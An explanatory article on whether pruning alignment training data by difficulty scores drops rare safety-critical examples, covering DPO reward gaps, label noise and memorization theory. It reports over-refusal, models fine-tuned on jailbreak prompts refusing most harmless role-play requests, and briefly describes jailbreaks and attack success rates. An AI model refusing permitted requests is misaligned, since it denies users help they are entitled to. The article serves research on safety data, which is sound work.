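# Does pruning hard training examples remove rare but safety-critical behavior?

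## How alignment data are pruned, and which examples are at risk

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large corpus. They then train it on alignment data, a much smaller collection of examples that show it how to follow instructions, answer usefully and decline requests that could cause serious harm.

Data pruning means removing part of a training set by a rule before training begins. (Pruning a model's weights is a different operation.) Many pruning rules use a difficulty score, which measures how hard an example is for a given model. The developer ranks the examples by score and discards those at one end of the ranking. The discarded examples may include a disproportionate share of the unusual cases on which safe behavior depends, such as an odd kind of request that the model should refuse, or a harmless message that looks like an attack.

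### Demonstrations, preference pairs and prompts

The simplest alignment data are demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs and needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing both with a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training.

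Reinforcement learning uses prompts without a response to copy. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For a math problem, the checker can compare the result with a known solution. For open conversation, the checker can be another language model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for all three. These are the figures for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

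| Form of data | Examples | From safety datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,268,468 | 89,642 (4.0%) |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 104,869 | no safety category |

Safety data are a small minority even before pruning. The smallest of the three safety sources supplies 927 preference pairs, less than 0.5% of the total, and any one unusual kind of refusal presumably accounts for a fraction of those.

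### Why developers discard part of the data

Cost is the plainest reason, and reinforcement learning shows it best. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo developers ran 20 GPU nodes to generate answers and 8 to train on them. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days on an early version of their software and 6 on a later one. Prompts that teach nothing waste that time. The method gives each answer a weight

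A_i = r_i − mean(r),

where r_i is the answer's score and the mean runs over all answers to the same prompt. If every answer earns the same score, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Before training the smaller model, the developers therefore had it answer each prompt eight times, and they dropped the prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. From one source of chat prompts they cut both ends, removing those where sampled answers matched a reference answer too closely and those where they hardly matched it at all. The second cut was aimed at noisy prompts and overly difficult ones alike, with a single threshold for both.

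Label noise is a separate reason to prune. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined five open preference datasets with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. In four of the five, the reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one for 20–30% of pairs. The labels on those pairs may still be correct, because reward models make mistakes too, most likely on unusual prompts.

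There is also evidence that a smaller dataset can be enough. Djuhera and colleagues filtered the five datasets by prompt quality, difficulty and reward, and ended with a mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks after training on the mixture, compared with 54.0 after training on TuluDPO.

Their first attempt scored below TuluDPO on coding and instruction-following tests. The researchers traced this to the filter, which had reduced the share of some kinds of task. Reasoning, for example, made up 9.1% of TuluDPO but only 5.6% of the new mixture. They put about 20,000 examples back, relaxing the quality requirement for some of them. They did not protect safety examples in this way. They had safety labels for every dataset, with 95–98% of the material rated safe, but left the labels out of the filtering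 recipe because earlier work had found no significant correlation between them and performance after training. None of the 14 benchmarks measures refusals, so a similar loss among the 2–5% not rated safe could have gone unnoticed.

### Which end to cut

A keep-easy rule retains the easiest examples, and a keep-hard rule retains the hardest. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) defines these rules in terms of margin, which for a simple classifier is the distance between an example and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Keep-easy retains examples at a distance of at least a threshold α, and keep-hard retains those at a distance of at most α. For language models, the margin is the model's score for the correct or preferred answer minus its score for the alternative.

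Some methods for pruning alignment data keep the easy examples, and others keep the hard ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked preference pairs by their loss under models that had not trained on them. Training on the easiest half of one widely used dataset gave better chat performance than training on all of it. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, instead kept the adversarial prompts that most often drew harmful replies from the model they were training. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of learning, that a slightly modified version of the keep-hard rule is optimal when examples are plentiful relative to the dimension of the input, and that keeping easy examples is optimal when examples are scarce.

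Random pruning selects a subset by chance, regardless of difficulty. Researchers use it mainly as a control. A model trained on half the data may get worse because it saw less, so researchers need to compare it with a model trained on a random half to tell how much of the damage comes from the pruning rule.

### Rare, difficult, mislabeled, safety-critical

Discussions of pruning often conflate four properties of training examples. Rarity is about how often a kind of example occurs in the dataset. Difficulty depends on the model, so the same example can be hard for one model and easy for another. A mislabeled example contains an error, such as a preference pair with its two responses swapped. An example is safety-critical if a wrong response could harm someone, and such examples have no characteristic loss or margin.

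These properties can occur in any combination. A dataset may contain only one example, or none, of a user asking whether a charcoal barbecue is a good way to heat a bedroom during a power cut, but a capable model can identify the carbon monoxide risk, so the example is rare and easy. Arithmetic examples are often common and hard. Mathematics makes up about 17% of TuluDPO, yet one of the examples that Gao and colleagues found near the limit of a 7-billion-parameter model's ability was a request to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one.

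An example can be both rare and hard, such as a parent asking in Filipino how much fever syrup to give a child who has already had a cold remedy. The right answer depends on recognizing that the two products may contain the same drug. Other examples are hard only because their labels are wrong. Among the most difficult pairs in their data, Gao and colleagues found a request to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response punctuated the line, while the preferred one also added an unrequested travel description.

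The barbecue and fever syrup questions are safety-critical, unlike the sum and the ferry examples. A rule that keeps easy examples would tend to keep the barbecue question and drop the syrup question. A rule that keeps hard examples would tend to keep the syrup question and the ferry error but drop the barbecue question.

The main problem is telling atypical examples from mislabeled ones, because a difficulty score can give both the same value. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two standard collections of small images. In each training set, 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and the rest were ordinary. The images were then ranked by the probability that the network gave to each one's assigned label. Without any further intervention, the atypical and mislabeled images overlapped heavily at the bottom of the ranking, and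 the overlap grew during training until the ranking could not separate them.

Atypical and mislabeled images separated more clearly in the ranking when the researchers showed the network randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images. The atypical images rose because the added evidence helped the network learn them, while the mislabeled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. This result comes from image classifiers with artificial noise, so it only suggests a possible risk for language models. Still, deleting everything at the bottom of a ranking generally treats atypical examples as if they were mislabeled. Mislabeled examples need to be corrected or removed, but a model can learn atypical ones if developers add similar data or give them more weight in training.

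*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) also separates atypical examples, which are rare but valid members of the data distribution, from outliers, which lie outside it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that when researchers treat the two as the same, a model may fit the noise and miss the genuine variety. One popular noise filter keeps only examples with a small loss, on the assumption that they are clean. According to *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (2024), earlier research showed that this filter fails when some classes are much rarer than others.

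The evidence so far suggests that hard preference pairs are not mostly labeling errors. Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of one dataset. The swap did not help, though it should have undone much of the harm those pairs did in training if wrong labels were the main cause. The examples they printed from the middle of the difficulty range had correct labels and required skills such as calculation or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Developers who keep only easy pairs to clean their data may therefore remove many that were labeled correctly.

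### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Some safety-critical examples are easy to overlook because they contain nothing harmful. For example, a teacher might ask a model to pretend to be a master thief with no respect for rules and explain to a class how it will steal the moon. The model should play along, even though the role-play and the talk of ignoring rules resemble a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to get around a model's safety training. If training data contain many real jailbreaks and few harmless lookalikes, the model can learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal.

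Attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful response. Gupta and colleagues had three automatic judges vote on each response, and used one of the three to count refusals of harmless prompts. Attack success rate can mislead without that second count, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned only on adversarial harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, up from 20–22%. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of harmless lookalikes, the refusal rate fell to 30–51%. Leaving out a whole category is more drastic than pruning it by difficulty, but the result gives a reason to count the lookalikes among the examples at risk. A rare safety-critical example is therefore a correctly labeled example of an uncommon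 situation in which a wrong response could cause serious harm or wrongly deny help.

### Three links in the argument

Pruning hard examples removes rare safety-critical behavior only if three things are true of the same data and the same model.

The score has to rank the rare safety cases as hard. This is less obvious than it sounds. Gupta and colleagues put 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and sampled 64 replies to each. For 2,607 of the prompts, not one reply was harmful. By that score more than half of the attacks were as easy as they could be, very likely because the model had already been through safety training, and a model without that training might produce another ranking. (For a keep-hard rule the condition turns round, and the danger is to safety cases that the score ranks as easy.)

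The rule then has to remove those cases more often than chance would. Even random pruning can eliminate a small category. If a dataset holds three examples of some kind of request and a developer keeps a random half of the data, all three disappear about one time in eight. A keep-easy rule is worse than random pruning only if it removes them more often than that. Whether it does depends on where the threshold lies and on any exceptions, such as a minimum number of examples per category.

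Finally, pruning removes the behavior only if the remaining related examples do not make up for the missing ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) bases its theoretical argument on the fact that a learner can infer the right label for an example from others of the same kind if there are many, but not if the example is the only one. A language model, however, may have already learned the behavior in an earlier stage of training, or may generalize it from a similar kind of request.

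The argument fails if any one of its steps fails. If the model finds the barbecue question easy, pruning that keeps easy examples will keep it, however rare it is. The fever-syrup question stays in the data if the developer exempts medical prompts from pruning. And if both questions are removed but the model still warns about carbon monoxide and double doses, pruning has done no harm on those questions.

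## How difficulty and margin scores rank a rare example

Every difficulty score compares a model's behavior on an example with the example's label. None of the scores measures how often that kind of example occurs or how much harm a wrong response would do. A rare safety example can therefore rank anywhere, depending on the formula, the model used to compute the score and, to some extent, chance.

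### Scores from image classification

Researchers developed the older scores between 2018 and 2023 for image classifiers, which give a probability to each possible label. The EL2N score (short for "error L2-norm") measures how far those probabilities lie from the assigned label. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined it as

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖,

where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities for example x, y is a list with 1 at the assigned label and 0 everywhere else, and E is an average over training runs from different random starting points. Suppose a classifier sorts requests into "answer" and "refuse", and the correct label is "refuse". If the classifier gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.14. If it gives 0.2, the score is 1.13.

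The same researchers proposed GraNd, the average size of the loss gradient:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖,

where ℓ is the loss on the example and ∇ℓ its gradient with respect to the network's weights. They proved that leaving an example out of one training step changes the progress on any other example by at most a constant times this gradient's size. A low score therefore means that the example has little influence at that step. A high score guarantees nothing, because large gradients from different examples can cancel out. After a few epochs (passes through the training data), EL2N approximates GraNd and costs less to compute.

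Developers compute both scores early in training, when a network has mostly learned the common patterns. A rare example tends to have a large error at that stage, and therefore a high score, but so does a mislabeled one. Paul and colleagues found that the highest-scoring images included unrepresentative members of a class, odd camera angles and label noise. They advised caution about excluding such examples without a validation set to check the effect, since one of them may be the only representative of its group.

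On a set of images in 100 classes, difficulty scores did not correlate with memorization values, which measure how much a network's success on an example depends on having trained on that example. A model may therefore depend on an example with an unremarkable difficulty score.

A language model's response consists of many tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own error. If a correct refusal differs from an ordinary reply in only a few tokens, averaging over the whole response can make a serious error look small.

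A forgetting count records how often a network gets an example right and then, the next time the example comes up in training, gets it wrong. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced this score:

F(x) = number of times t at which the network is right at t and wrong at t + 1.

Examples that the network never learns rank at the top, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most forgotten images had wrong labels, and none of the images that the network learned and never forgot did. With the original labels, the most forgotten images had uncommon features. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that examples near the bottom of the ranking are correctly labeled, but those near the top include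 both mislabeled and rare examples.

Forgetting counts don't carry over easily to alignment data. Gao et al. and Gupta et al. both trained for a single epoch, so each example came up only once, with no later pass to show whether the network had forgotten it. To count forgetting, a developer would have to test the model on the examples repeatedly during training, which takes much more compute.

Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability of the assigned label fluctuates. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, computed

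U(x) = average over k of SD(P_k, P_(k+1), …, P_(k+9)),

where P_k is the probability given to the assigned label after epoch k and SD is the standard deviation over a window of ten epochs. They kept the examples with the highest values. A probability that stays at 0.95 throughout training gives a score of 0, and so does one that stays at 0.05. A probability that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 0.32.

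A rare safety example would get a high score and survive if the network is still learning it, but if the network never learns it, it would get a low score and the rule would discard it along with the trivial examples. He et al. regard this as an advantage, because the hard images that their method removed were likely mislabeled. One showed a cowboy boot but was labeled "buckle", which was not entirely wrong because the picture included a small buckle. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that heavy pruning by this score could delete whole classes of images.

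### Counting harmful responses

For adversarial prompts, a developer can measure difficulty by sampling. Gupta and colleagues defined a prompt's harmful rate as

hr(p) = h / K,

where K is the number of sampled responses and h is the number that at least two of their three judges called harmful. Any single judge makes peculiar mistakes on long role-play prompts, which is also where unusual safety cases are likely to turn up.

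They excluded prompts with a rate of 0, since there were no failures to learn from, and prompts with a rate of 1, which had no safe response to imitate. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A rate of 0.094, or 6 harmful responses out of 64, separated the harder half from the easier half. In the easier half, 39% of the prompts had produced exactly one harmful response.

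Counts this small are noisy. A prompt with a true rate of 9.4% would usually produce between 4 and 8 harmful responses, so it could fall on either side of the boundary each time responses are sampled. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no harmful responses, in which case it would drop out as if its true rate were zero.

The harmful rate also ignores severity, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. It measures only how often a model responds harmfully, so a prompt that occasionally produces a very dangerous response ranks below one that often produces a mildly objectionable response. Nor does it count wrongful refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. If a model refuses to play a master thief who steals the moon, the rate stays at 0 because a refusal is not a harmful response.

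### Scores for preference pairs

DPO supplies its own difficulty score. Its implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the frozen copy, and β is a positive scaling factor. The implicit reward gap is the reward of the preferred response y_w minus that of the rejected response y_l:

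g = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) treats preference pairs with a small implicit reward gap as difficult and keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps.

The gap measures how much training has changed the model's preference, not how strong the preference is. Before training, the gap is 0 for every pair, even where the model already strongly favors the right response. If a rare pair resembles nothing in the training data, its gap may stay close to 0 while most ordinary pairs move to positive gaps. The rare pair can then rank as hard even though the model answers it well.

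Training can also push a rare pair's margin below 0. Most preferred responses in a general dataset comply with the request, and training on them may make the model more likely to comply with every request, including in the few pairs where the compliant response is the rejected one.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can move the gap a great deal in either direction. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which means a gap of 1 corresponds to a change of 100 in the difference between the two log-probabilities. A change that large usually takes many tokens to build up. If a pair contains a two-sentence refusal and a page of harmful instructions, the page may largely determine the score. Qi and colleagues tried dividing each reward by the length of its response, but the undivided version did better on their benchmark.

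The validation loss by which Gao and colleagues rank pairs is a function of the same gap:

L = −log σ(g), with σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

To compute it, they randomly split the dataset in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other. They do this three times and average the three losses for each pair.

The loss falls whenever the gap rises. If the same model computes both, the pair with the largest gap has the smallest loss, the pair with the next largest gap has the next smallest loss, and so on. The two rankings are therefore identical except that one is the reverse of the other. (Qi and colleagues multiply the gap by β again inside the loss. That changes the values but not the order.)

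Averaging across models can make the rankings by gap and by loss differ. Suppose three models give pair X gaps of 0, 0 and 0, and pair Y gaps of 3, 3 and −3. Pair Y ranks as easier by average gap, because its gap is larger (1 against 0), but as harder by average loss, because its loss is also larger (1.05 against 0.69). Pairs on which the models disagree are the most likely to switch order between the two rankings.

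Random halving makes the scores of small categories depend partly on chance. If a dataset contains two examples of an unusual refusal, the model that scores one has trained on the other only when the split separates them, which happens about half the time. In about one case in eight, none of the three splits separates them, and both examples look harder than they would if one had.

The difficulty of a pair also depends on the rejected response. In the three easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues printed, the preferred response was clear and the rejected one was baby talk full of giggling and bouncing. A question about heating a bedroom with a charcoal barbecue would probably be easy if its rejected response were similar, regardless of what the model knows about carbon monoxide. The same question might be among the hardest if the rejected response were fluent and friendly but left out the warning.

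An external reward-model margin uses a separately trained model R to judge both responses:

m = R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l).

A large positive margin suggests that a pair is easy, and a large negative one suggests that its label is wrong. Gao and colleagues grouped their pairs into three levels of validation loss and compared the groups' margins, using scores from the reward model ArmoRM and ratings by GPT-4. The hardest pairs tended to have more negative margins, but the three distributions overlapped so much that the margin was a poor guide to how hard a pair was for the model being trained.

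For a rare safety example, the margin depends on what R learned from its own training data. If that data contained few similar refusals, R may score the more detailed answer above the refusal, which gives the correct label a negative margin. A developer who treats negative margins as labeling errors would delete the pair, or swap its two responses and train the model to comply.

### Five pairs

The following made-up dataset has five preference pairs. The gaps include the scaling factor β, and one model computes all of them.

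| Pair | Content | Gap | Loss | Keep easiest three | Keep hardest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A clear recipe against baby talk | 4 | 0.02 | kept | dropped |
| B | A full summary against one that misses the main point | 1 | 0.31 | kept | dropped |
| C | Two good cover letters | 0.1 | 0.64 | kept | dropped |
| D | A rare correct refusal | −1 | 1.31 | dropped | kept |
| E | A labeling error | −3 | 3.05 | dropped | kept |

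In pair D, a user asks for a cheerful note to persuade an elderly neighbor to hand over her bank card and PIN. The preferred response declines, and the rejected one writes the note. In pair E, a user asks for a birthday invitation for the same neighbor. The labels are swapped, so the preferred response refuses needlessly and the rejected one writes a good invitation.

Keep-easy retains the easiest three pairs and removes D and E, including the model's only example of this refusal. Keep-hard retains only D and E, so the model trains on the refusal but also on an example of turning down birthday invitations.

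The scores cannot distinguish the refusal from the error. In both pairs the model leans toward writing the note while the label favors declining, and a negative gap measures only that disagreement. Another model might well give the refusal −3 and the error −1, for instance if the request for the bank card was phrased very innocently. The table would then have the same gaps, losses and cuts. A developer who discarded only the hardest pair as probable noise would remove the error in the original case and the refusal in the other.

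Even if both are kept, the labeling error has more influence on training, because DPO weights each pair in proportion to σ(−g), which is 0.73 for D and 0.95 for E. Qi and colleagues justify their rule by showing that, among pairs with gaps of 0 or more, this weight is greatest near 0. They describe negative gaps as undesirable because they indicate a reversed preference. Yet their method ranks pairs by signed gap, so those with the most negative gaps come first.

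Real data contain such mixtures. Gao and colleagues judged that two of the three hardest pairs they printed were mislabeled. One was the ferry example. In the other, the prompt asked whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets followed from a short text. The rejected response was "Yes", while the preferred one discussed passports and never chose an option. The third pair, a long passage about machine learning, seemed hard because of its content.

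### How much depends on the scoring model

Two runs of the same training procedure can rank an example differently. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 networks of one design on CIFAR-10 and found that scores generally varied more between runs for hard examples than for easy ones. They then averaged the scores over five runs, split the dataset at the median, and repeated this with another five runs. Depending on which type of score they used, 5–20% of the images fell in a different half the second time.

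Toneva and colleagues earlier reported a correlation of 97.6% between forgetting counts from two sets of five runs. The results are compatible, because two rankings can agree closely overall while many examples near the threshold are kept under one and pruned under the other. This hardly affects average accuracy, since an example of similar difficulty usually replaces the one that is pruned, but a category with only three examples may have no substitute.

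An example's score also depends partly on the design of the model that computes it. Paul and colleagues found that EL2N scores from one network could be used to prune data for another, and concluded that the ranking was a property of the dataset. Kwok and colleagues agree that the common scores largely measure a single kind of difficulty, but they found statistically significant differences between designs for many individual images. Only a minority of images had scores that did not depend on the model, and the scores of eight images were enough to distinguish two families of networks.

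Language models also partly agree on which examples are difficult. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs across 40 DPO runs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the models learned the pairs in a very consistent order. Ranking the data with a 3-billion-parameter model helped a 7-billion-parameter model, though slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking.

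Qi and colleagues selected 10% of a dataset with each of three scoring models and trained a reward model on each selection. The reward models' overall benchmark accuracy ranged only from 74.9% to 75.9%, which the researchers took as evidence that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. But different selections could produce similar averages, so the result doesn't show whether all three would include any particular rare pair.

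A mismatch between the scoring model and the model to be trained is a particular concern for safety data. If the scoring model's own DPO training included thousands of refusals, refusal pairs will tend to have large gaps, and a keep-hard rule will discard them as easy even if the model to be trained has never seen one. A related problem occurs when the scoring model has already trained on the same pairs. A rare pair may then look easy only because the model memorized it.

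### Telling rare examples from labeling errors

Several methods try to separate the two by recording how a model treats an example over the whole course of training, instead of relying on one final number. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, a 2020 paper, averages the margin over all epochs:

AUM(x, y) = average over epochs of [z_y − largest other z],

where z_y is the network's raw score for the assigned label and the other z are its raw scores for the remaining labels. To decide how low is too low, the method adds fake examples that behave like mislabeled ones and assumes that anything with a similar or lower average is mislabeled. A correctly labeled example that the network persistently gets wrong would fall below the line too.

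*Dataset Cartography* (2020) applied the idea to text. It tested whether examples with low confidence, meaning a low average probability for the assigned label over training, might be mislabeled. The researchers flipped the labels of some easy examples, retrained the model and trained a simple detector to recognize the flipped examples by their confidence. On a set of about 40,000 language puzzles, the detector flagged only 31 as mislabeled. Because the artificial errors came from easy examples, the detector had little opportunity to learn how a rare but correct example differs from an error. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) replaced the average with the whole sequence of probabilities and trained a second network to tell clean examples from mislabeled ones.

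In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), Maini, Garg and colleagues trained a network on one half of a dataset until it got every example right, then continued training on the other half only. For each example in the original half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never got it right again. The network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it did not forget examples that were merely complicated.

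A plausible explanation is that the other half contains many correctly labeled examples that contradict a wrong label, but few that contradict the label of a rare example. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the method achieved an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. Scores computed from ordinary training achieved AUCs from 0.58 to 0.90. The method also worked on film reviews, where all ten sentences that the researchers listed as forgotten soonest had the wrong label.

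Forgetting speed might still fail to separate the refusal in pair D from a wrong label. A request for a cheerful note to a neighbor looks much like many harmless requests in the other half of the data, where the preferred responses comply. Training on those examples would contradict the refusal almost as directly as it contradicts a wrong label, so the model might forget both at the same speed. The rare images in the experiments were uncommon members of a class, whereas this refusal is an exception to a common pattern.

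*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found a similar limit with entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible labels. Entropy generally fell during training for correctly labeled images and stayed high for mislabeled ones, but on its own it could not reliably separate mislabeled images from hard, correctly labeled ones. The researchers therefore also tracked whether the classifier's prediction matched the assigned label at each point in training. Predictions nearly always matched the labels for easy images, sometimes matched for hard but correctly labeled ones, and hardly ever matched for mislabeled ones.

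A developer could try the same thing with preference pairs by computing the gap at several checkpoints. If pair D's gap rose above 0 at some checkpoints and pair E's stayed negative at all of them, the developer could tell the two apart. This would help only with refusals that the model can at least partly learn, because a refusal it gets wrong at every checkpoint would look the same as a labeling error.

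## What learning theory predicts when rare examples are removed

Learning theories make different assumptions about whether a model can work out the right response to a deleted example from the remaining data. Vitaly Feldman's theory of memorization deals with examples whose labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data. The theories behind keep-easy and keep-hard pruning assume that one simple rule determines every label. A language model's refusals probably fall between these two cases.

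### Examples that appear only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in foliage. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. A few subpopulations are very common and many are rare, so some appear only once in the dataset. The learning algorithm is not given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance.

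An example that appears once may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to appear again, or from one so rare that it will almost never appear again. An algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from the data, so it has to fit both kinds of example to do well on the subpopulations that reappear.

Feldman proved that the expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

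best achievable error + τ × S,

where S is the number of once-only examples that the trained model gets wrong, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency, and E is the average over the frequencies it might have. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear more than once. Removing some examples and training on the rest is also a learning algorithm, so the bound applies to pruning.

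Getting rare examples wrong can add substantially to a model's error. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, and the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common one, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples then appear only once, and each one that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With two possible labels, a model that guesses on these examples has an error 4 percentage points above the best achievable error of 8.5%.

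Even with some label noise, fitting a once-only example is still the best policy if its label is more likely to be right than any other label, although the model will sometimes fit a mistake. But the penalty for not fitting once-only examples almost disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, because these examples then all come from subpopulations too rare to affect average error much.

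Members of a real subpopulation are similar but not identical, so the theory also has to assume that fitting one example affects how the model treats the others. If that effect is weak, the penalty shrinks in proportion. Later researchers used information theory to reach a similar conclusion, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

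### A thousand rare request types

Suppose that users send 1,000 rare types of request, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that a developer collects 100,000 requests at random. The probability that a given type appears exactly once is

100,000 × 0.00001 × (1 − 0.00001)^99,999 ≈ 0.368.

About 368 types therefore appear once. Another 368 do not appear at all, and the remaining 264 appear at least twice.

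The 368 types that appear once make up about 0.37% of future requests. If the developer deletes their examples and the model then fails on all of these requests, average accuracy falls by at most 0.37 percentage points. A developer could easily miss a drop of that size, because the standard error on a random test of 10,000 requests is 0.3 points for a model with 90% accuracy. Yet the deletion removes all direct training for 368 types of request, and if a service handles a million requests a day, about 3,700 of them would be of these types.

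Keeping a random half of the data would remove every example of about 239 of the 632 types the developer had collected. Keeping the easier half would remove all 632 types if every rare example ranked in the harder half, and none if they all ranked in the easier half.

Now suppose the same 1% of requests consists of 100,000 types, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. About 990 types would appear once in the developer's data, but together they would make up only 0.01% of future requests, so learning them would barely improve average accuracy.

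Feldman's bound counts every error equally, so it understates the importance of rare safety-critical requests, where errors do more harm. If a wrong response to such a request does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the request matters as much as an ordinary one that is 1,000 times as common.

### Deleting memorized images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They measured how far a network memorizes training example i as

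mem(i) = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i).

The influence of a training image on a test image is how much including the training image raises the probability that a network classifies the test image correctly. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs. The researchers instead trained thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

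About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average ones, even though they included outliers and mislabeled images.

Feldman's theory also predicts that accuracy on individual test images will depend on individual training images. To check this, the researchers looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary much less. In ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images depended this strongly on only one training image.

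The researchers then deleted the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network 100 times:

| Test images | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in high-influence pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 images, less than 9% of the test set, accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points of accuracy lost overall. Accuracy on these images dropped by 27 points.

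The researchers chose the 888 images for their dependence on the deleted ones, so that drop is not an estimate for rare examples in general. The highest influences also came mostly from near-duplicates, although more than 80% of the pairs had lower influences and usually showed similar subjects photographed separately. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, adds that models probably memorize all examples from the rare end of a distribution, but that only some of these significantly affect any test example.

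A rare example may also help a model with other kinds of examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

Feldman and Zhang deleted images by memorization value, which takes too much compute for routine use. A difficulty score that takes less compute may or may not delete the same images, depending on the dataset. The scores that Paul and colleagues tested did not track memorization, but Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found a rank correlation above 0.7 between memorization and EL2N on ImageNet, so a keep-easy rule based on EL2N would discard many memorized images there.

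In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out of the final step made little difference. Similarly, deleting an example from alignment data may have little effect if the language model learned the behavior earlier.

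### Why the amount of data matters

Sorscher and colleagues studied pruning with perceptrons, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and classify by the sign of the total. In their theory, a "teacher" perceptron with weights T gives each random input x the label y = sign(T·x). A "student" perceptron has to learn the teacher's rule from these examples. Pruning works as follows:

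1. Briefly train a student, called the probe, on all P examples.
2. Compute each example's margin, m = J·(yx), where J is the probe's list of weights.
3. Keep the fraction f of the examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those examples alone.

The effect of pruning depends on P/N, the number of training examples per weight. When this ratio is large, keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size. When it is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than random pruning, and keeping the easiest is better.

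Easy examples lie far from the teacher's boundary and show its rough direction. Hard examples lie close to the boundary and show its exact position, which is of little use until the student has learned the rough direction. The researchers saw the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained a neural network on the remaining examples.

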